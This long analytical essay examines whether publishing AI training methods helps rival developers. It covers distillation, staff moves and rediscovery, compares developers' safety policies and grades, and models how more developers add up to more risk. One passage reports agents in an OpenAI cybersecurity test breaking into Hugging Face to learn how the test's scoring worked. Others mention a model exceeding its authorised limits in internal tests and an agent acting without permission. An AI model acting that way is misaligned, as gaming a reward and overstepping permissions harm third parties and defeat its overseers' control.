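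Reuters reports that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors and the US Treasury Secretary has threatened sanctions. It also reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

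China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). At a meeting in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from architectural changes, and DeepSeek has denied deliberately adding synthetic data to V3's pre-training.

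### How much of the catching up distillation explains

One estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, by way of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and on compute alone researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind. The actual lag is about six and a half. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which 80,000 Hours likens to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. (If the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, half of a 16-fold gap is a 4-fold one.)

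Distillation is unlikely to account for the whole difference between 13 months and six and a half, because that would leave no role for published research, hired staff or Chinese companies' own inventions. DeepSeek's more efficient architecture is public, and others have tested parts of its method.

Epoch AI similarly estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but calls the evidence patchy. Some of that evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the reduction from distillation in that case.

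An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that the distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation improves a model only to a limited extent. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) considers a stronger model's outputs an excellent starting point for teaching a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

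The sceptics have the stronger case so far. The accusers have good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale, but very little evidence of how much worse the models would have been without it.

### Staff and theft

Someone who leaves a frontier developer for a rival can take the training method itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain why this is hard to prevent. A few lines of pseudocode can convey an important technique, so one person can memorise it. Many people in the company have to know the technique, because it is useful only if engineers and other staff apply it. A former employee may not realise that something they remember is a trade secret.

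The RAND team consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, who consistently put human intelligence at the top of their list of threats. This includes bribery, planted job candidates, and researchers who reveal too much in friendly conversation at conferences. The specialists thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could benefit from former employees' carelessness. These are judgements about what could happen, and nobody has counted how often such things do happen.

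Few cases are publicly known, which is only mildly reassuring because a company may never notice that knowledge has leaked through a conversation. The RAND researchers illustrate the risk from former employees with a 2025 US indictment of a Chinese national who had worked for a large American technology company. Prosecutors alleged that he uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start his own company. Toner (2026) warned the Senate that intrusions and insiders could also give Chinese companies algorithmic secrets, training data and hardware designs.

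The receiver still needs chips, data and engineers, as it would with a published method, though an experienced recruit brings some of the tacit knowledge that a paper leaves out. Stolen weights can also reveal part of a method, because they contain traces of the techniques used to train them.

Staff moves don't always help developers behind the frontier. Epoch AI notes that some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, while others move from poorer institutions to richer ones. It also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. This may be changing, as more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and a growing share of them stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours.

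A leading developer that stops publishing gives its rivals more reason to hire its staff or spy on it. Some of the knowledge it would have published will then spread through hiring and spying instead, though more slowly and to fewer people.

### Independent rediscovery

Followers can also work out a method themselves, often after seeing that it is possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can easily spot some insights in a finished product, such as the idea of a reasoning model, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, several other developers produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative $4\times10^{25}$ for o1.

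In these cases the follower gets almost nothing from the leader except the knowledge that the approach works. It needs its own researchers and has to run its own experiments, including the ones that fail.

Independent rediscovery is difficult to prove because a model doesn't show where its developers got their ideas. In the disputed case of R1, the American agencies allege that DeepSeek trained the model partly on other companies' outputs. But DeepSeek had published GRPO months before o1 appeared, and the ByteDance team's first run, with plain GRPO, later raised a base model from near 0% to 30% on AIME with no stronger model to imitate. DeepSeek therefore had a method that could train a model to reason without a stronger model's outputs, though this doesn't establish whether it also used such outputs.

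Secrecy delays a follower only until it learns the method another way. Suppose a follower has a constant chance of learning a method through a leak, with an average wait of one year, and an equal and independent chance of rediscovering it. On average, the follower will have the method within six months, so publishing it immediately would save the follower six months. The real waiting times are unknown and surely differ between methods. They are probably short for a simple idea that users can recognise in the product, and longer for a way of preparing data that leaves no outward sign. Publication adds most to the spread of methods that are hard to detect from the product.

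### The reports of a widening lag in November 2026

Tom's Hardware published its forecast of a nine-month Chinese lag on 27 November 2026, when Chinese companies faced new limits on both rented chips and distillation. The forecast might seem to show that publication contributes little, since such limits should matter little if published methods were enough to keep followers close.

Most of the detail came from a Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Unnamed sources said Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot reportedly expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. One source said Moonshot had begun distilling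 Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use.

Tom's Hardware wrote that the gap would grow to nine months if the obstacles to distillation slowed Chinese development further, but it named no source for the estimate. A nine-month gap would be within the range of 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, eight days before the article, so it can hardly have affected any model finished by then. It requires licences for overseas data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

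Tom's Hardware used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on it, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Western companies had also just released much stronger models. Either change could explain some of the apparent decline, even if Chinese developers were working as fast as before.

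Release dates also distort estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind the US frontier. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models only every few weeks or months, so the measured gap depends on when the last one came out. While GLM-5.5 is late, the lag appears to grow every day, and it may shrink abruptly when the model is released.

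By contrast, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a 20 November report that China could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cyber capabilities. Their main example was an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was five months older. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, but it does not suggest that the lag is growing.

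Better evidence may come in 2027, because the two restrictions should take effect at different times. Chan told VOA that obstacles to distillation affect post-training, which produces the smaller updates between major releases, while limits on rented chips affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind the other two after February, rented chips were probably important.

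Even that comparison would reveal little about the effect of published methods, because all four companies can read them. A wider lag would show that published methods are not enough to keep a follower close when chips and distilled data are scarce. Measuring how much the methods contribute would require knowing how far behind the same companies would be without them.

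## Whether the developers who follow are less careful

The case for keeping a training method secret is stronger if later developers who get it will use it more recklessly than the company that invented it. A careful developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before releasing it. It also commits in advance to safeguards for a model that has those abilities, protects the weights from theft, and delays the release if the safeguards aren't ready.

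Outsiders can read a company's commitments and some of its test results, but they see very little of its security. They learn whether it will accept a delay only when it has a reason for one.

### Published safety policies

Some developers publish a frontier safety policy, which sets capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards). One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

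METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares AI companies' safety policies. METR, a research organisation that proposed such policies in 2023, had found twelve companies with a policy by December 2025. It checked each policy for nine elements, including thresholds, protection of model weights, and conditions for stopping a model's deployment or development.

| Company | Elements covered, out of nine | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
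|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 8 | Yes | No |
| Magic | 7 | No | Yes |
| xAI | 6 | Yes | No |
| Naver | 5 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 5 | No | Yes |
| Cohere | 4 | No | No |

The policy of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that has never led the field, covers the same nine elements as Anthropic's. A follower can evidently write a complete policy. But the number of elements doesn't measure how strict the commitments are or whether the company keeps them.

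None of the twelve companies is from mainland China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to June 2026, found that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still had no published framework, and neither did the French company Mistral. By then, twenty companies had promised to publish one, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. So by METR's count, at least eight had not done so.

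### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its index, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. The table shows three of the six areas and whether each company answered the institute's questionnaire.

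| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | C− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | No |
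| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The top three companies average 2.3 and the other six average 0.75. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between the same three and the rest.

The risk assessment grades cover testing for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all document their tests, try to draw out a model's full abilities (partly by testing versions that don't refuse requests), and use outside testers. Meta does somewhat less. xAI reported nothing on whether its models could automate AI research, and the other four companies gave the reviewers little or nothing to assess.

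The main weakness of the index is that a company that publishes nothing may still have run tests. The institute relies on public information and the questionnaire, and it can't verify what companies claim. The three companies with the lowest scores didn't answer the questionnaire. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered it and whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful developer would therefore lose marks for being secretive or for disagreeing with the institute about superintelligence.

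Disclosure can't explain all of the gap, because the current-harms grades depend partly on how models perform in standard safety tests, and DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse on those tests than the other companies. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got better grades on current harms than Meta and xAI, two American companies with far more chips than most followers. The reviewers gave xAI an F after reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale.

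xAI is also an awkward case for the idea that lateness leads to carelessness. In Scher's data on catching up, its Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the capability levels, yet the company has a failing grade. It fell from fourth place to seventh between the two editions of the index, and it left the questionnaire unanswered for the first time since the first edition. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the same period.

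The index covers only developers with highly capable models. It excludes poorly funded groups that could use a published method in a few years, once the method needs less compute. Nobody has measured how careful such groups would be.

### Chinese developers and their regulators

The reviewers thought the three Chinese companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. The institute had given the reviewers a summary of China's binding laws, local rules and voluntary technical standards so that they would not judge a Chinese company only by whether it published the documents usual in the West.

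They still thought that leaving the matter to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" about the dangers of highly advanced systems. That criticism is fair if the regulations don't deal with those dangers. But a company that follows strict government rules could be as safe as one that takes precautions voluntarily, and the grades don't measure how well Chinese regulators enforce their rules.

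The three companies also differ from one another. Z.ai answered the questionnaire and has some procedures for responding to incidents and for reducing the risks of using its models internally. Alibaba Cloud disclosed more than the other Chinese developers about its models' tendency to act against their instructions, and one reviewer thought the company had dealt properly with an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. The reviewers reported no such progress at DeepSeek.

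### Security and the release of weights

Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include commitments to protect model weights. Little is known about whether companies keep these commitments. The Future of Life Institute did not try to grade this kind of security because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it.

A developer that releases a model's weights has no need to guard them, but it can't withdraw the model afterwards or watch how people use it. Mistral and the three Chinese companies all release open-weight models. Asked about ranking last in the index, Mistral said that the framework did not suit its approach to development, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral has a point, because outsiders can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, but a company that releases weights can still test the model beforehand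 and publish a safety policy.

The clearest contrast in care is between how Anthropic and Z.ai released models with similar abilities. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working programs to exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations. By September, anyone could download the Z.ai model that reportedly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party drew attention to the match, and say that a user could remove the Z.ai model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

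The comparison depends on a report from an American company that the committees do not name in their foreword. The later release was also somewhat less dangerous, because software makers had five months beforehand to repair flaws that Mythos had found. Even so, one developer restricted a model because of its ability to attack software, and a follower gave everyone access to a model with a reportedly similar ability.

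The committees also describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for breaking into computer systems, run by a DeepSeek model. This shows that people misuse open-weight models, but not that the attack would have failed without one. Criminals use closed models too, although the developer of a closed model can close their accounts.

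### Military and intelligence programmes

States can also be followers, but neither METR nor the Future of Life Institute grades them. Military and intelligence agencies disclose very little about any models they train, so the public evidence is mainly official statements and what governments do with companies' models.

A state may take risks that a company would refuse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, assume that a very advanced system is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. If a government believes that the first state to have such a system will dominate the others, it may decide that losing the race is worse than losing control of the system. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid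 falling behind a rival.

That fear could affect the leading state as much as the others. Rendall and colleagues criticise the Trump administration for treating safety rules as obstacles to winning, and they find little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least in public. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country in a race. None of this rules out a secret programme, which outsiders would not see if the state hid it well.

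Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most mental work as well as people). Several of the people behind these projects dismissed concerns about safety. The survey is old, and most of the projects were presumably far from the frontier, but it suggests that a wider group of developers would include some who don't think the danger is real.

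The House committees' report of November 2026 links Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, to China's military, the PLA, in an annex entitled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force". Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. The committees also claim that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power support Chinese developers through heavy losses. These allegations come from politicians who want American companies to depend less on Chinese models. The Future of Life Institute records that Z.ai and Alibaba have publicly denied American allegations that they support the Chinese military.

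Even a proven connection would show only that the army had access to a capable model, not how carefully it tested or supervised the model. The public record doesn't establish that either.

There is slightly more evidence about the American military, because it uses commercial models. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use. Anthropic later lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. When journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He also said the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. A developer can therefore be relatively careful by the index's standards and still not know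 how a government uses its model.

### An experiment on falling behind

Comparing companies cannot separate the effect of being behind from the effects of differences in wealth, law and outlook. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tried to separate these effects by putting similar people in different positions. They recruited people online, paired them, and told each player to act as a company competing with the other to develop a technology.

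In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, as the table shows.

| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival chose Safe | Payoff if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

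$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{n_U}{T}$$

where $n_U$ is the number of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, $T$ is the total number of rounds, and $p_{\max}$ is 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. People who took bigger gambles in a separate test did not choose Unsafe more often either.

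The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players imitated their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80 to 90% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain and depends on what both players did in the previous round. The next table shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe change with each additional step a player is ahead, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's fullest model.

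| Player's previous choice | Rival's previous choice | Change in odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and it is not significant ($p = 0.113$) when the model leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again. In a simpler model that ignores these combinations of position and previous choices, position has no significant effect. Winners tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers, partly because Unsafe moves a player forward faster.

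The rules may have encouraged risk-taking for reasons that have little to do with fear of losing. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns $50 + 9 = 59$. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins and earns $100 + 8 + 2.4 = 110.4$. The risk of a setback is only 10%, even if the maximum is 90%, so the expected payoff is 99. A player who expects to lose also has no reason for caution, because only winners and players who tie can suffer a setback.

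Real catastrophes would be different, since they could harm everyone, including the competitors and the public. Companies also have regulators, reputations and more than one rival. About 44% of the players were from South Africa and 11% from Poland, and there is no particular reason to think that they would decide as the executives of an AI company do. (One of the two researchers received funding from the Future of Life Institute for a study of this kind.)

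The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that followers are less careful because they are behind. It better supports the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, although even that finding came from an unplanned analysis.

### Retreats and accidents at leading developers

The leading companies have also weakened their own safety policies. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that promise with a commitment to consider pausing under conditions that depend on its competitors. OpenAI's policy now lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less cautiously, and the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities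 grow* (2026) interprets the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was also on the panel, said in a comment for the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release systems even when it was "demonstrably unsafe to do so".

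The leading developers also have gaps in their testing. No company in the index ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the reviewers assessed. Such a trial measures how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing its model only after its own staff had used it widely for some time. Its leadership can also overrule the group that advises it on safety. No company scored higher than D+ on its plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

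OpenAI had one of the highest grades for risk assessment, but in July 2026 agents it was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward.

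OpenAI's response provides some evidence on the other side. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. When the index came out in July, the leading companies were saying they would support a pause only if their competitors stopped too. OpenAI's pause was brief and partial, but the company did not wait for its competitors to stop.

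Accidents like this are a poor way to judge which companies are more careful. The leaders have the most capable models, so they will probably encounter new kinds of failure first. They also disclose more. If a follower's agents had broken into another company's computers during a test, outsiders might never have learned where the attack came from.

### Lateness as a predictor of carelessness

Companies behind the frontier generally publish weaker safety policies and fewer test results, but lateness is probably not the main reason. Anthropic was once a follower, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, after GPT-3, and it now has the highest score in the index. Followers also tend to have less money for safety staff, and many work under different laws or release their weights strategically. Nine companies are too few to separate these causes.

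The argument against publishing training methods requires only that some of the developers who follow can afford to use a method and would be more reckless with it than its inventor. Z.ai, which released its newest model openly, is a plausible example, and DeepSeek and Mistral have given outsiders little reason to trust their precautions. Mistakes by leading developers don't weaken this part of the argument, because a careless follower still adds risk.

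Those mistakes do weaken the claim that leaders would use the extra time to make their systems safer. Bostrom's example was a developer with enough of a lead to spend six months on safety. Companies whose safeguards depend on what their rivals do may spend that time on safety only if they feel sure of staying ahead. A longer lead could give them that confidence. But OpenAI paused its training after an attack by its own agents, so the pause is not evidence that a comfortable lead makes a developer careful.

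## How more developers add up to more risk

Even if some followers are careless, it takes a further argument to show how much they raise the total risk. The simplest one is arithmetic. Suppose developer $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of causing a catastrophic failure in a given year, and no developer's chance depends on what happens to the others. The world gets through the year only if every developer avoids failure, so the total risk from $n$ developers is

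$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Nobody has measured $p_i$ for any developer. The percentages in the next three subsections are invented and only show how the formula behaves.

### Independent failures

If three developers each have a yearly risk of 1%, their total yearly risk is $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%. If ten less careful followers join them, each with a yearly risk of 3%, the total rises to $1 - 0.99^3 \times 0.97^{10}$, or about 28%.

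| Developers | Total risk in one year |
|---|---|
| Three at 1% | 3.0% |
| Thirteen at 1% | 12.2% |
| Three at 1% and ten at 3% | 28.4% |

The middle row separates the effect of numbers from the effect of carelessness. Ten newcomers as careful as the leaders would add 9 percentage points to the yearly risk, and being less careful than the leaders adds another 16. Small yearly risks also accumulate. Over ten years, the three leaders alone would have a 26% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and all thirteen developers together would have a chance of over 96%.

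If the existing developers have a total risk of $P$, a newcomer with risk $p$ raises it to

$$1-(1-P)(1-p) = P + p(1-P)$$

The newcomer therefore adds $p(1-P)$ to the total risk. We multiply by $1-P$ because the newcomer's failure changes the outcome only if nobody else fails. A follower with a risk of 3% adds 2.9 percentage points if it is the fourth developer and 2.2 if it is the thirteenth. Each newcomer adds a little less risk than the one before, but always adds some.

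Publication adds risk only by giving the followers the method sooner. If all ten would have obtained it six months later anyway, the total risk for the year would be about 17% without publication and 28% with it. Publication then adds 12 percentage points, less than half of the 25 that the followers add over a full year.

### Failures with a common cause

The formula assumes failures are independent, but they may have a common cause. Suppose every developer uses the same flawed training algorithm, and in 3% of years the flaw makes all ten careless developers fail. In the worst third of those years, it makes the three careful ones fail too. The total risk is then 3% a year, the same as the risk from a single careless developer. The first careless follower raises the total from 1% to 3%, and the other nine don't raise it further.

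A newcomer raises total risk by its own risk of failure multiplied by the probability that no other developer fails when it does. That probability is $1-P$ if failures are independent, and zero if the newcomer fails only when others do.

Partial overlap in the causes of failure lowers the total risk less than one might expect. Suppose a shared flaw accounts for all of the leaders' 1% risk and for one percentage point of each follower's risk, while the rest of each follower's risk comes from its own mistakes. The total is then about 19%, compared with 28% when all failures are independent. It stays near 3% only if the followers' additional mistakes also coincide.

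Failures can also be correlated because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists the difficulty of preventing unintended power-seeking as one source of such correlation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the problem is hard and every developer has a 30% risk of failure, and a 90% chance that it is easy and nobody fails. Each developer's average risk is 3%, as before, but the total risk from ten developers is 9.7%, compared with 26% if their risks were independent. The tenth developer adds only about 0.1 percentage points, because someone else will probably fail if the problem is hard and nobody will fail if it is easy. Limiting the number of developers helps most when the problem is moderately difficult, so that careful developers usually succeed and careless ones often don't.

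Bostrom pointed out that publication makes developers more likely to share the same flaws. This somewhat weakens the case against publication, because a newcomer that shares the leaders' flaw adds less new risk.

The formula can also understate the risk, because it counts only catastrophes that one developer causes alone. Carlsmith points out that the misbehaviour of many separate systems could add up to a catastrophe even if no single system caused it.

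### Developers with different standards

Carlsmith observes that once some developers can build systems that plan strategically, more and more will be able to, unless someone prevents it. Without coordination, these developers will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives. Some may be overconfident about their systems or dismissive of the harm a failure would do. Others may accept more risk for the sake of profit or power, or work in places without the laws and liability that restrain their competitors. If safety requires substantial caution, a larger group of developers is more likely to include one that isn't cautious enough.

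The least careful developer can add a lot to the total risk. In the example with thirteen developers, raising one follower's risk from 3% to 20% increases the total from 28% to 41%. That is slightly more than adding six followers at 3% each would increase it.

Reckless developers may also advance faster, because they spend less on safety and more on capability. According to Carlsmith, careful developers might then lower their standards to keep up, or they might keep their standards and fall behind, so that the least cautious developers have the most powerful systems. But Carlsmith adds that responsible developers often have better access to money and talent, which makes the second outcome less likely.

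Even a reckless developer will probably test its system and fix the obvious faults out of self-interest, because a system that plainly ignores instructions is of little use. The danger is a system that behaves well in tests but badly later.

Competition doesn't always lead to disaster, either. Pharmaceutical companies also benefit from being first, and Carlsmith suggests that markets, regulation and legal liability may keep their safety standards up. Whether AI developers will face similar pressure is an empirical question. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. So one can accept that more developers add up to more risk without thinking that catastrophe is nearly certain.

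### When one optimist is enough

A large group can cause harm even if all its members are careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents who could each take an action that affects everyone, such as releasing a powerful new system. Each agent wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. The action's true value is $V^*$, but each agent sees only an estimate, equal to $V^*$ plus a random error.

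If the action is harmful, $V^*$ is negative, and an agent mistakenly judges it worthwhile when the error is larger than $-V^*$. This happens with probability $p = 1 - F(-V^*)$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is at most $x$. The probability that at least one of $N$ agents makes the mistake is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N = 1-F(-V^*)^N$$

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and $V^*$ is −1. A single agent takes the harmful action 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent takes it is 40% with three agents, about 50% with four, and 89% with thirteen. As the group grows, the average of its estimates becomes more accurate, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which becomes more inflated.

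Publishing a training method is an action of this kind, because one developer can make the method permanently public. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep that secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good.

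Agents who understand the problem can correct for it. Each should ask what the action is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, because the agent's own decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of the model, an agent deciding alone could act on any estimate above zero, but the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and about 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, likewise calls it a mistake to think that the curse affects all agents as such. But to make the correction, each agent must know roughly how many others there are and doubt its own judgement accordingly.

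Agents can also agree to make decisions together. In 1974, American microbiologists halted research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

Another reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that history doesn't support a general rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissenters have often brought progress, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Neither answer shows that AI developers are now too ready to act, but under the formula, a harmful release still becomes more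 likely with each additional developer able to make it, if developers decide independently.

### Why a larger group is harder to stop

The same reasoning applies to anything that needs everyone's cooperation, such as the pause in AI development that Barnett and Scher have in mind. If each frontier developer had an independent 90% chance (another invented figure) of agreeing to a pause and keeping to it, the chance of all of them complying would be 73% with three developers and 25% with thirteen.

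Barnett and Scher extend the concern to models that are harmless in themselves but can help with AI research, because their spread lets more groups work at the frontier.

Even if all failures had one common cause, a larger group of developers would find it harder to stop once somebody discovered that cause. This argument doesn't depend on how likely each newcomer is to cause an accident, but it does assume that a pause would be desirable and would need every capable developer. A pause among the leaders alone could still be useful if the others were years behind.

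### A race in which only the winner matters

So far each developer's risk has been a fixed number. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, treat it as a choice that depends on the competition. In their model, $n$ teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

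The larger $\mu$ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at $1-e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$, so the gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is $\varepsilon/n$. Neither raising nor lowering safety pays when the two are equal, and so

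$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or 1 if that is smaller. The chance of disaster is $1-\mu/(en)$, and it rises with the number of teams because each has less chance of winning and therefore less to lose by being reckless.

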